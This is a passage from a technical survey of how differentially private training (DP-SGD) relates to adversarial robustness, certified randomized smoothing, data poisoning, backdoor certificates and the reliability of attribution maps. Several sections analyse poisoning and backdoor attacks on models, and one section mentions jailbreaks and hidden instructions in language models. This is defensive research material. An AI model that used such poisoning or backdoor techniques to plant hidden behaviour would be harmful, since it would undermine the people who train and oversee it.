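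If T goes up fourfold while σₙ stays the same, the noise term in the attack bound doubles. But longer training at the same σₙ also uses more of the privacy budget. To keep ε fixed, σₙ has to grow with √T, as Xu and Chen note in their analysis of accuracy. The noise term then goes up fourfold too, so training privately for longer looks worse than the √T factor alone suggests.

### Why the bound does not settle the question

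Xu and Chen read this bound as evidence that DP-SGD makes a model more vulnerable, but it is only an upper bound on the loss. The bound could rise from 2 to 10 while the true loss stayed at 1. To prove that noise lowers robustness, they would need to show that a lower bound on the extra loss caused by attacks rises with the noise. Their lower bound is for the loss on unaltered images. It also holds under attack, because attacks can't make the loss smaller, but it reflects only the private model's lower accuracy.

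The bound cannot be used to rank private and ordinary training either. Its first term contains the clipping limit, C. Ordinary training doesn't clip gradients, so their actual lengths would replace C, and these may be much larger. Private training could therefore have the smaller upper bound, despite the noise.

Large parameters are also an imperfect sign of vulnerability. In the network that Xu and Chen analyse, doubling every parameter doubles every score, so the highest score stays the highest. The upper bound on how much an attacker can change the scores doubles too, but exactly the same changes to the input fool the network. Vulnerability should depend on how large the noise is compared with the useful part of the parameters, which the feature-to-noise ratio reflects more closely than parameter size does.

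Their experiments with artificial data offer more direct support. When they increased the noise, the network's loss under a PGD attack at r = 0.02 rose for some classes and groups, but not all.

On real images, Xu and Chen trained private networks with ε = 3 and attacked them at r = 4/255. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. The drop on CIFAR-10 does not show what privacy contributed, because Xu and Chen did not train the same network without privacy, and ordinary networks also collapse under such attacks. Bu and Zhang cite an ordinary ResNet50 whose accuracy on ImageNet falls from 76.13% to 0.00% at the same r.

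For MNIST, Bu and Zhang's results provide a rough control, although their network and settings were different. At r = 4/255, their ordinary network and their private network with ε = 8 each lost 1.4 points, while the private network with ε = 2 lost 2.2. If private training reduced robustness here, the effect was small.

Xu and Chen also tested the feature-to-noise ratio by adding a plain border to each image and shrinking the result to the original size, which made the object smaller. With the largest border, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 97% to 86%, and accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. This fits the theory, but a smaller digit also helps an attacker who may change every pixel by the same r, because less of the image supports the right answer, so an ordinary network might have failed in the same way.

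The appendix repeats the border experiment with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and varies the number of training examples for the digit 5. With 100 examples, accuracy on that digit was 71% without an attack and 60% with one. With 3,000 examples, both figures were 97%. Another experiment, which did not include attacks, found that freezing the least important parameters during training improved accuracy. All the networks in these experiments were trained privately, so the results do not supply the missing comparison with non-private training.

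Another of Xu and Chen's results limits what Bu and Zhang's success implies. The SimCLR features came from public photos that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Xu and Chen trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy on unattacked photos was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Public features may therefore help much less with private data that look different, such as medical scans, and the robustness may not carry over.

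### When the stated ε is too low

Comparisons at a fixed ε also assume that the software delivers the ε it reports. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that this assumption can fail in Opacus, the library that Xu and Chen used. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but the software then divides that sum by a number that depends on the dataset. In recent versions, that number is the expected batch size rounded down. For some datasets, one extra record can raise it from, say, 255 to 256, which makes the noise in every parameter 0.4% smaller. With a million parameters, an attacker who can isolate the noise could estimate its size to within about 0.07%, and so detect the extra record.

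The problem gets worse as models grow, because more parameters give a better estimate. Wang and colleagues confirmed leaks beyond the stated guarantee in four published methods, though they tested small datasets and an attacker who sees the update from a training step. An outsider who can only query the finished model would find this harder. The finding makes it less certain that two studies with the same ε provide the same privacy. It does not explain the contrast between Bu and Zhang's settings at ε = 2, because neither the clipping limit nor the learning rate changes the noise relative to the clipped gradients.

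### Language models

Developers also apply differential privacy to language models. According to Wang and colleagues, Google has trained one called VaultGemma and describes it as the most capable private language model in the world. The experiments by Tursynbek, Boenisch, Bu and Zhang, and Xu and Chen all used image classifiers, so they don't show whether differential privacy makes a language model easier or harder to manipulate. Bu and Zhang list language models as a subject for future work.

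The results for images do not carry over directly to jailbreaks and hidden instructions, because these attacks have no equivalent of the limit r. Private training could make a model worse at refusing harmful requests or ignoring hidden instructions if the examples that teach this are rare, since clipping and noise do most damage to rare patterns. But developers often teach this behaviour in a separate stage, with examples they wrote themselves and do not need to keep private. Ordinary training in that stage would avoid the problem.

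A fair test would fine-tune copies of one language model with and without DP-SGD, at several clipping limits and learning rates. The image studies show why the test needs several private copies: vulnerability caused by poorly chosen settings could be mistaken for an effect of private training. Researchers would also have to adapt the attacks to each copy, since existing attacks were developed against ordinary models and may work less well on private ones.

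## Can the noise used for privacy also protect against attacks?

Random noise can make a classifier provably robust to small changes in its input, and the first proof of this kind that worked for large networks used differential privacy. However, this noise has to be added to the input every time the model is used, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to gradients during training. A developer who wants both privacy and provable robustness therefore needs both kinds of noise. Private training also guarantees some protection against poisoned data, but the guarantee is useful only when ε is small and few records are poisoned.

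### Treating pixels as records

Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can change the probabilities of a procedure's results. Robustness requires that a small change to an input not change the answer. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that differential privacy can provide robustness. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

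The classifier adds random noise to each image, so its score for a label varies from run to run. Let E[A(x)] be the average score of one label for image x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise makes the scores (ε, δ)-differentially private for every change α up to some length L, then

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + α)] + δ.

This follows from the definition of differential privacy. An average score depends only on the probabilities that the score exceeds each value between 0 and 1, and the definition limits how much each of those can change. Leaving δ aside, an attacker can at worst divide the leading label's average score by e^ε and multiply a rival's by e^ε. The answer therefore cannot change if

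leading score > e^(2ε) × next score + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

Suppose the average scores are 0.9 and 0.1, δ is zero and ε is 1. An attacker can push the first score no lower than 0.33 and the second no higher than 0.27, so the predicted label cannot change. At ε = 1.2 the limits are 0.27 and 0.33, so the label is no longer guaranteed.

The noise can be added to the image or to an early layer. The post-processing property, which also protects a privately trained model after release, extends the guarantee through the remaining layers, whatever their design. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small separate network that reconstructs each image before passing it to an existing classifier, which then needed only brief retraining. The average scores of a noisy network cannot be calculated exactly, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise and allows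 for the sampling error.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a given size would alter the result. For changes with an overall length of up to 0.1, PixelDP reached 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by 8.5 points on ImageNet, from 77.5%, and by 9.2 points on CIFAR-10, from 95.5%. A change of length 0.1 is so small that, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo, it alters each colour value by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

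### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a much larger radius from the same kind of noise by dropping differential privacy from the proof. Their smoothed classifier adds bell-curve noise to an image many times, asks an ordinary classifier for a label each time and returns the most common one. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change shorter than

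R = (s / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left.

With s = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of this length could alter one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photo by about 3. The usual test attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by up to 8 steps, so its length can reach 1.74, which is outside this guarantee.

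The proof is based on the worst possible classifier that gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies of the original image. After the attacker shifts the image, copies further along in the direction of the shift become more common, and copies further back become rarer. So the shift does the most damage to a classifier that is right only on the 90% of copies furthest back. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, 1.28 standard deviations from the original image. With s = 0.5, that distance is 0.64. A shift of 0.64 puts the image on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies get the right label. With any shorter shift, the right label keeps its majority, and every other classifier with 90% accuracy on noisy copies of the original image does at least as well.

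Since this worst classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. With the same noise and probabilities, PixelDP's condition gives a radius of only about 0.2, even with the best choice of ε and δ. Differential privacy led to the first guarantee, but the guarantee can be proved without it, so Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP.

They trained smoothed ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with different amounts of noise. The table gives the best result for each radius.

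| Noise s | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Radius (overall length) | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered photos correctly, so even the weakest guarantee lowers accuracy by about 9 points. But no future attack can push accuracy below the certified figure if its changes stay within the radius. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photo's 150,528 inputs, shifts each colour value by a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

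Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photo and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Sampling leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that a stated radius is wrong. It also limits the certified radius to about four times s at that confidence, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. Predictions without a certificate are faster. With 100 copies, each took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

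### Noise in the input and noise in the gradients

Smoothing and DP-SGD both use bell-curve noise, but they guard against different changes.

| | Randomized smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Into each input, when someone uses the model | Into the summed gradients, during training |
| The change it covers | A small change to one input | Adding or removing one training record |
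| What the guarantee limits | The effect on the answer | The effect on the probability of each possible model |

A smoothed classifier may have memorised its training records, because smoothing does not limit what it learns from them. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting training data. DP-SGD produces a model with fixed parameters, and its guarantee does not limit how that model responds when an attacker changes an input. Unless the developer chooses the training settings carefully, the model may be easier to fool than an ordinary one.

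### Training for both guarantees

Smoothing a privately trained model does not weaken its privacy guarantee, because smoothing is post-processing. Training is the harder part, since smoothing works well only if the underlying network can classify noisy images, and networks learn this from noisy copies of the training images. Both these copies and adversarial examples made from the private training images contain information about those images.

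Early methods dealt with this by heavily changing the training procedure. Secure-SGD (Phan and co-workers, 2019) was the first to aim for both privacy and robustness guarantees. It combined PixelDP with a form of private training that spreads noise unevenly over the gradient. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) then proposed StoBatch, which adds noise to the training images and to a hidden layer. StoBatch builds its adversarial examples from the noisy images instead of the originals, so the privacy guarantee extends to them by post-processing. Both sources of noise also contribute to a single robustness guarantee. The method needs an additional network (an autoencoder) and a special loss function.

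Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, found a simpler method that barely changes ordinary DP-SGD. For each training image, they make several noisy copies, average the gradients of the original and its copies, and then clip the average to length C. If they clipped each gradient separately, an image with four copies could move the sum by 5C, which would weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging first keeps the image's total contribution within C, so ε does not change. They smooth the trained model when it makes predictions.

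The next table gives their results with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, measured without smoothing, followed by certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. The smoothing noise was s = 0.25.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% / 83.6% | 89.3% / 55.5% | 94.8% / 9.5% |
| DP-SGD alone | 98.1% / 88.3% | 85.9% / 53.2% | 89.7% / 3.3% |
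| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 98.1% / 95.7% | 84.8% / 75.8% | 87.6% / 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 98.1% / 96.0% | 84.0% / 75.9% | 87.9% / 44.3% |

Compared with private training alone, adding noisy copies lowered ordinary accuracy by at most about two points and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8%. Adversarial copies did only slightly better and took much longer to make, so Wu and colleagues advise against them. On CIFAR-10, their method certified up to 2.5 times as many images as the best earlier method at the same level of privacy. They took the earlier methods' results from another paper rather than rerunning those methods.

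The table does not show how much worse private training makes a certified classifier, because the ordinary networks were not trained on noisy images. A fair comparison would train a non-private network on noisy copies as well. The first two rows also do not show that DP-SGD lowers certified robustness. DP-SGD did better than ordinary training on MNIST and slightly worse on Fashion MNIST, and both CIFAR-10 figures are below the 10% expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 network was also pretrained on public ImageNet photos.

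Wu and colleagues also investigated why DP-SGD alone leaves some inputs vulnerable to attack. On MNIST, the loss of the private networks had a small gradient for many test images but a very large one for others, so a small change to those images could greatly increase the loss. The researchers suggest that clipping is responsible, because it keeps the network from properly learning unusual examples. Training on noisy copies made these large gradients rarer.

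### A guarantee against poisoned data

Private training comes with a limit on poisoning that needs no extra noise. If one record can hardly change the result of training, neither can one malicious record. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to k records by changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so with δ = 0 and D′ as the poisoned version of the dataset D,

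Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S].

The outcome S can be anything the attacker wants, such as a model that labels one particular patient healthy. If clean data would produce such a model in 5% of training runs, ten malicious records can raise this to at most 13.6% at ε = 0.1. The limit soon becomes useless as ε or k grows:

| Records changed, k | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20 |
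| 5 | 1.6 | 148 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 | 10.7 trillion |

At ε = 3, the privacy level in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the factor for ten records is e^30. The guarantee would then allow an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion on clean data to become certain. An attacker who wants to make an outcome ten times as likely has to change at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, but perhaps only one at ε = 3. If the guarantee covers adding or removing records, replacing one counts as two changes.

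DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the limit further. With k poisoned records, the allowance for failure grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, ten poisoned records add almost 13 percentage points to the limit on the probability of any outcome. An attacker might therefore cause an outcome that would never happen with clean data, which is impossible when δ is zero.

### Do private models resist poisoning better than the guarantee implies?

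Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models, such as logistic regression, whose training adds noise to the loss function or to the finished parameters. Their attack uses gradients to choose which records to alter and how. In one test with 317 training points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to move the model towards chosen parameters. Half the squared distance to that target averaged 3.43 after the attacker altered ten points and 1.20 after altering all 317. In another test, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records was enough to push a private model's prediction for a poor wine towards a high score.

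The attacks always achieved less than the formula allows. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The formula is based only on the privacy guarantee, so a closer analysis that includes how the model learns might prove better protection. Alternatively, the attacks may have been too weak. The history of failed defences makes the second reason hard to dismiss, and the gap narrowed as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

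Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, provide better evidence that something other than the formula contributes to the protection. They tested DP-SGD itself on purchase records, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10 photos, and it helped even when ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. When an attacker gave random training examples wrong labels, DP-SGD halved the loss of accuracy. It also stopped an attack that used a single poisoned image to get one chosen test image misclassified. When the attacker could add several poisoned images, DP-SGD increased the number needed for the attack to succeed.

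Their explanation is that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. In one test, they labelled 100 blends of a dress and a coat as dresses and added them to the training set. The blends had longer gradients than the clean pictures throughout training. The difference was greater when the network had already learned from clean data, because it had little left to learn from the clean pictures. Clipping removes the advantage in length. With a limit of C = 1, a poisoned example with a gradient of length 50 gets the same weight as a clean one with a gradient of length 1.

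This protection does not depend on a small ε, so a developer could get at least part of it by clipping gradients without adding much noise. It is weak against an attacker who uses many poisoned examples with ordinary-looking gradients. DP-SGD also did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that in federated learning the noise can even help the attacker by hiding the signs of a poisoned update from the server's filters.

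Poisoning can also be used to test privacy. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used it to investigate whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proof guarantees. Suppose changing one record makes some outcome appear in 30% of training runs instead of 10%. Leaving δ and sampling error aside, the true ε must then be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The attack thus gives a lower limit on ε, which can be compared with the upper limit from the privacy proof. A survey of later audits, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), cites evidence that real privacy may exceed the proven level in realistic conditions, and that models with the same proven ε can leak quite different amounts depending on their training settings. A good result for one private model, against poisoning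 or leaks, may therefore not hold for another with the same proven ε.

### One certificate for training and use

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input, so neither smoothing nor the poisoning formula alone covers it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines them in one certificate. It treats training and use as two noisy steps. For each step, it calculates the smallest δ at every value of ε, instead of at just one, and merges the two resulting curves numerically.

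The simplest case uses a different kind of training, Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. Suppose there are 100 models and two labels, and picking a model at random and adding noise of s = 0.5 to the image gives the right label 90% of the time. An attacker who inserts ten records can affect at most ten models. In the worst case, those ten were always right and are now always wrong. They supplied 10 of the 90 percentage points, so the other 90 models supplied 80 and were right 88.9% of the time. Those 90 models now have to be right 55.6% of the time to keep an overall majority. By the argument for smoothing, they will stay above that level as long as the attacker changes the image by less than 0.54. This radius was 0.64 without poisoned data, so protecting against ten bad records reduces it by about a sixth.

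When DP-SGD replaces the separate models, the paper proves stronger guarantees than the factor e^(kε) gives. That factor is calculated as if every malicious record had its full effect, but DP-SGD draws random batches. If each record has a 0.256% chance of entering a batch, as in one of the paper's examples, 77% of batches contain none of 100 malicious records. The certificates were stronger than those from an earlier analysis of DP-SGD, which also failed to account for batches with several malicious records.

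The combined certificate applies to the majority answer over many training runs, so the developer has to train many models to estimate it. Answering with the vote of all these models also uses more of the privacy budget than relying on a single model. The paper tests the method only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy can fall as the guarantee gets stronger.

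## Does private training make a model's explanations less reliable?

Differentially private training usually makes attribution maps noisier and can change them a great deal. The maps also tend to score worse on tests of faithfulness. But most of the private models in those tests were also less accurate, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from privacy itself. Federated learning appears to do little harm as long as the participants hold similar data.

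A speckled, confusing map can be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, or it can correctly show that the model responds to scattered pixels. A doctor looking at the map cannot tell which. A better explanation method would help if the map is unfaithful, but otherwise only a better model would.

### How attribution maps are computed

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) distinguish gradient-based from perturbation-based explanation methods in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy. Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the model's score is to a small change in each part of the input. Perturbation-based methods alter the input and record how the output changes.

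The simplest gradient-based map, called saliency, shows the size of the gradient of the chosen label's score f with respect to each pixel x_i, |∂f/∂x_i|. This map can miss pixels that matter. Suppose the score rises by 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score by 1.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, avoids this by starting from a blank image x′ and averaging the gradient on the way to the real one:

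attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i on the straight line from x′ to x.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer, which represents the image on a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, so its heatmap shows a few large blobs instead of fine detail.

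Occlusion, the most direct perturbation-based method, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls. If covering a dog's ear lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.4, the ear gets an importance of 0.5. KernelSHAP hides many combinations of parts and estimates each part's average contribution from the results.

### How noise and clipping could disturb the maps

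For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so any random error that DP-SGD leaves in the weights also appears in the saliency map. Suppose the useful weight is 0.01 at every pixel of an object and the error has a standard deviation of 0.02, twice as large. The object is then hard to make out in the map.

Occlusion would give a much clearer map of the same classifier. If the pixels are equally bright, covering a 16-by-16 patch measures the combined effect of 256 weights. The useful parts add up to 2.56, while the errors partly cancel and typically add up to 16 × 0.02 = 0.32, so the signal is eight times as large as the error. Both maps are faithful, but they describe the classifier at different scales.

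Noise could also make maps less stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. Its gradient map is H′(w·x) × w. If the input changes from x to x′, the map changes by at most

(largest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so doubling the weights quadruples the limit. In Xu and Chen's analysis, the noise in DP-SGD raises the limit on parameter size. Together, these results suggest that a private network's maps could vary more between nearly identical images, although both are upper limits and the true change may be much smaller.

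Gradient masking would be an extreme case. Boenisch and colleagues trained networks to demonstrate it, and most of the internal gradients in those networks were zero. A gradient-based saliency map of such a network would probably be useless, whatever the network had learned.

Clipping may also change the maps, because it limits the influence of unusual examples. A private network may therefore never learn a rare sign of disease that an ordinary network uses, and a faithful map of the private network should not highlight that sign.

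### Tests on images and time series

In *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) used 11 datasets. Five contained time series, such as heart recordings and pen movements, and six contained images, including faces, skin lesions and scanned documents. The researchers chose from seven network designs to suit the data, which gave 32 combinations of design and dataset. They trained each combination in four ways: normally, with differential privacy, with federated learning, and with both. They then applied nine explanation methods to the resulting 128 models.

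Four of their measures concern faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They report the results as average ranks, which show the order of the training methods but not the size of the differences.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | The loss of confidence when the most important patches disappear first, and when the least important do | Differential privacy alone came last in almost every case |
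| Infidelity | The change in output that the map implies, and the actual change | Differential privacy alone tended to come last |
| Sensitivity | The map before and after a tiny change to the input | Models without differential privacy usually did better, but for one design, ConvNeXt, private models did best on most kinds of image |
| Ground truth concordance | The highlighted area, and the shapes that determine the right label | Models without differential privacy clearly did better |

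The last measure needs data with a known correct explanation, so the researchers used artificial images whose label depends on certain shapes in the centre. Differential privacy spread the highlighted area into the irrelevant background. It also made the maps rougher on nearly all the datasets, with larger differences between neighbouring pixels or time steps.

However, the private models were much less accurate. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday photos, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 87.3% to 59.0% at ε = 5. On skin lesions it fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. On Wafer, a time series dataset with two classes, five networks trained privately with different settings all scored exactly 89.21%. They had probably learned to give every example the more common label, in which case no part of the input affected their predictions and a map could not show which parts mattered.

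Lower accuracy can also distort the measures. AOPC measures how much confidence a model loses when the important patches are removed, so a model that starts with less confidence has less room to fall. An ordinary network whose confidence drops from 95% to 20% loses 75 points. A private network that starts at 50% and drops to the same level loses only 30, even if its map marked exactly the right patches. The study is therefore good evidence that people who use private models get worse maps in practice, but weaker evidence that private and ordinary models of equal accuracy would differ in the same way.

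Maps from two perturbation-based methods, Occlusion and KernelSHAP, lost less smoothness under differential privacy than most gradient-based maps did. Saifullah and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of patches, within which random errors cancel, as in the linear classifier example. But they compared the methods only on smoothness, not on loss of faithfulness, and private training often changed the Occlusion maps considerably. Following their advice to use perturbation-based methods with private models will make maps easier to read, but may not make them more faithful.

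### Stronger privacy, poorer maps

If the noise makes the maps worse, they should improve as ε rises. Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues tested this in *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability* (2021), using a network that tells cats from dogs. They multiplied each photo by its Grad-CAM map, so that mainly the highlighted parts remained visible, and compared the network's confidence before and after.

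| Privacy budget ε | Average loss of confidence | Photos on which confidence rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 86.8% |
| No privacy | 2.1% | 95.0% |

The highlighted parts were a better substitute for the whole photo when privacy was weaker. Accuracy also rose as privacy weakened, by almost 25 points between ε = 1 and ε = 5, so this experiment does not separate the effect on explanations from the effect on accuracy either. Vague maps can also score well on this test, because highlighting the entire photo would not reduce the model's confidence.

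The researchers repeated part of the experiment on retinal photos from a dataset on diabetic eye disease. With ε fixed at 1, raising the clipping limit above 1 sharply reduced the performance of one small network, AlexNet, when it was given only the highlighted parts of the photos. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, a high clipping limit made private networks easier to fool without making them more private. A high limit may therefore damage both robustness and explanations, and a developer may be able to reduce both kinds of damage by lowering it, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

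### Comparing maps from private and ordinary models

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, came closer to separating privacy from accuracy. They used 6,000 chest X-rays, divided equally between tuberculosis, pneumonia and neither. They trained three network designs without privacy and with DP-SGD at ε = 0.4, 0.7, 1, 4, 7 and 10, starting from parameters learned on public photos. The ordinary networks were about 96% accurate. The private ones came close to this in almost all cases, except on the normal X-rays at low ε. (The privacy was somewhat weaker than these values suggest, because δ was 0.001, about six times the 1/n that Abadi and colleagues give as an upper limit.)

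The researchers compared the two maps for each X-ray that a private network and its ordinary counterpart labelled the same way. They first checked how often one map counted a pixel in favour of the label and the other counted it against. For integrated gradients and a related method, Grad-SHAP, the maps disagreed in this way on more than 45% of pixels, while two unrelated maps would disagree on about half. The researchers rejected both methods because they had set a limit of 15%. Grad-CAM exceeded the limit on 30% to 40% of the X-rays. Saliency always passed, but only because its scores are never negative, so its maps cannot disagree in this way.

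They then compared how the remaining maps ranked the pixels, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pixel pairs that two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average never exceeded 0.32, so on average the maps agreed on the order of at most 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller test on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

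Manna and Sett report that the private and ordinary networks gave the same label more than half the time in nearly 70% of cases, which implies that they agreed on half of the X-rays or fewer in the rest. This is puzzling, because two networks that are each right on 95% of X-rays must agree on at least 90%. Either some of the private networks were much less accurate than the summary suggests, or the measure of agreement is not simply the share of X-rays given the same label.

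### Where the two kinds of network diverge

To find the cause, Manna and Sett fed the test X-rays through both networks and compared their activity at each layer. A statistical test showed that the activity was related at almost every layer. They then measured how similar it was on a scale from 0 to 1, correcting for some X-rays looking alike. In the EfficientNet at ε = 10, similarity fell from 0.94 in the earliest layers to 0.44 in the last. It fell less in the other two designs, to roughly 0.6.

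Next they examined the gradient of the final score with respect to each layer's activity, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change at that layer. Gradient-based maps are built from this gradient. At almost every layer, the test found no relationship between the gradients of the private and ordinary networks. So the networks seem to detect partly similar things in an X-ray but respond differently to small changes in them.

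Manna and Sett found no relationship between the gradients and conclude that they are independent. But they used at most 600 X-rays to compare lists of many thousands of numbers, so they may have missed a weak relationship. The CIFAR-10 results also do not quite fit the explanation. In a ResNet-34 at ε = 4 and ε = 7, only the last two or three layers had apparently unrelated gradients, yet the maps still disagreed about as much as before.

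### Is a different explanation a worse one?

As Manna and Sett state, the comparison assumes that differential privacy should hide individual records without changing a model's overall reasoning, so a private and an ordinary network that give the same answer should do so for similar reasons. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that photos contain many redundant clues, so any two equally accurate networks may use different ones. Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study.

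Manna and Sett did not compare the maps of two ordinary networks trained from different random starts. If those maps also scored about 0.3, privacy would not explain the result, whereas a score of 0.8 would make privacy the likely cause. Manna and Sett also found no clear improvement as ε rose from 0.4 to 10, which would be surprising if the noise were the main cause. Clipping, which applies at every ε, or the longer training of the private networks could still be responsible.

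Federated learning without differential privacy can serve as a partial control, because it also produces a second model by a different training method. In one of Saifullah and colleagues' time series datasets, the maps of ordinary models correlated better with those of federated models than with those of differentially private models. Differential privacy therefore seems to change maps more than a new training run does. But the federated and ordinary networks may have started from the same parameters, because the researchers fixed their random seeds. The private networks were also less accurate.

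Whether the difference matters depends on which model makes the decisions. Manna and Sett tested whether a private model's explanations could stand in for those of an ordinary model, and their results suggest that they cannot. But a hospital that diagnoses patients with the private model needs maps that are faithful to that model, and comparing them with the maps of a model it never uses cannot show whether they are. Manna and Sett recommend keeping the ordinary model and adding noise to its maps, which leaves the model without the protection of DP-SGD.

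Tests of faithfulness on the private model itself also have problems. Most of them hide or alter parts of the image, which may make it unlike anything in the training data. Manna and Sett left out perturbation-based methods such as Occlusion partly because little is known about how private models behave on such images.

### Counterfactuals and noisy data

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the model would have given a different answer. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. Such an explanation is often more useful to the applicant than a list of scores, but noise in the model can make the advice wrong.

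Suppose a bank's original model approves a loan if income, in units of $10,000, times a weight of 1 is at least 3. The bank releases a private version in which noise has changed the weight to 1.2. According to the released version, an income of $25,000 is enough, but the original model requires $30,000. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 0.1, the original weight is above about 1.04 with 95% confidence, so a cautious counterfactual would be $29,000. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be about $34,400. Stronger privacy thus forces the bank to recommend a larger change to be equally sure that the advice will work. (At 95% confidence the advice can still fail, as the $29,000 does here.)

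Mochaourab and co-workers (2021) dealt with this problem for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. According to Manna and Sett, Mochaourab's group built a differentially private version and methods for finding robust counterfactuals. The problem does not arise if the bank makes its decisions with the private model, because a counterfactual for that model is then correct by definition. It returns when the bank retrains the model with fresh noise, because an applicant who followed last year's advice may be refused again.

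Other studies add noise to the data before training instead of to the gradients. Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, tested this on systems that detect unusual records. They found that the noise significantly affected explanations, and that the effect varied with the dataset and detection method. Manna and Sett report that Bozorgpanah and colleagues found that moderate masking of tabular data had little effect on explanation scores. Because these studies made the whole dataset noisier, their results are not direct evidence about DP-SGD.

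### Federated learning

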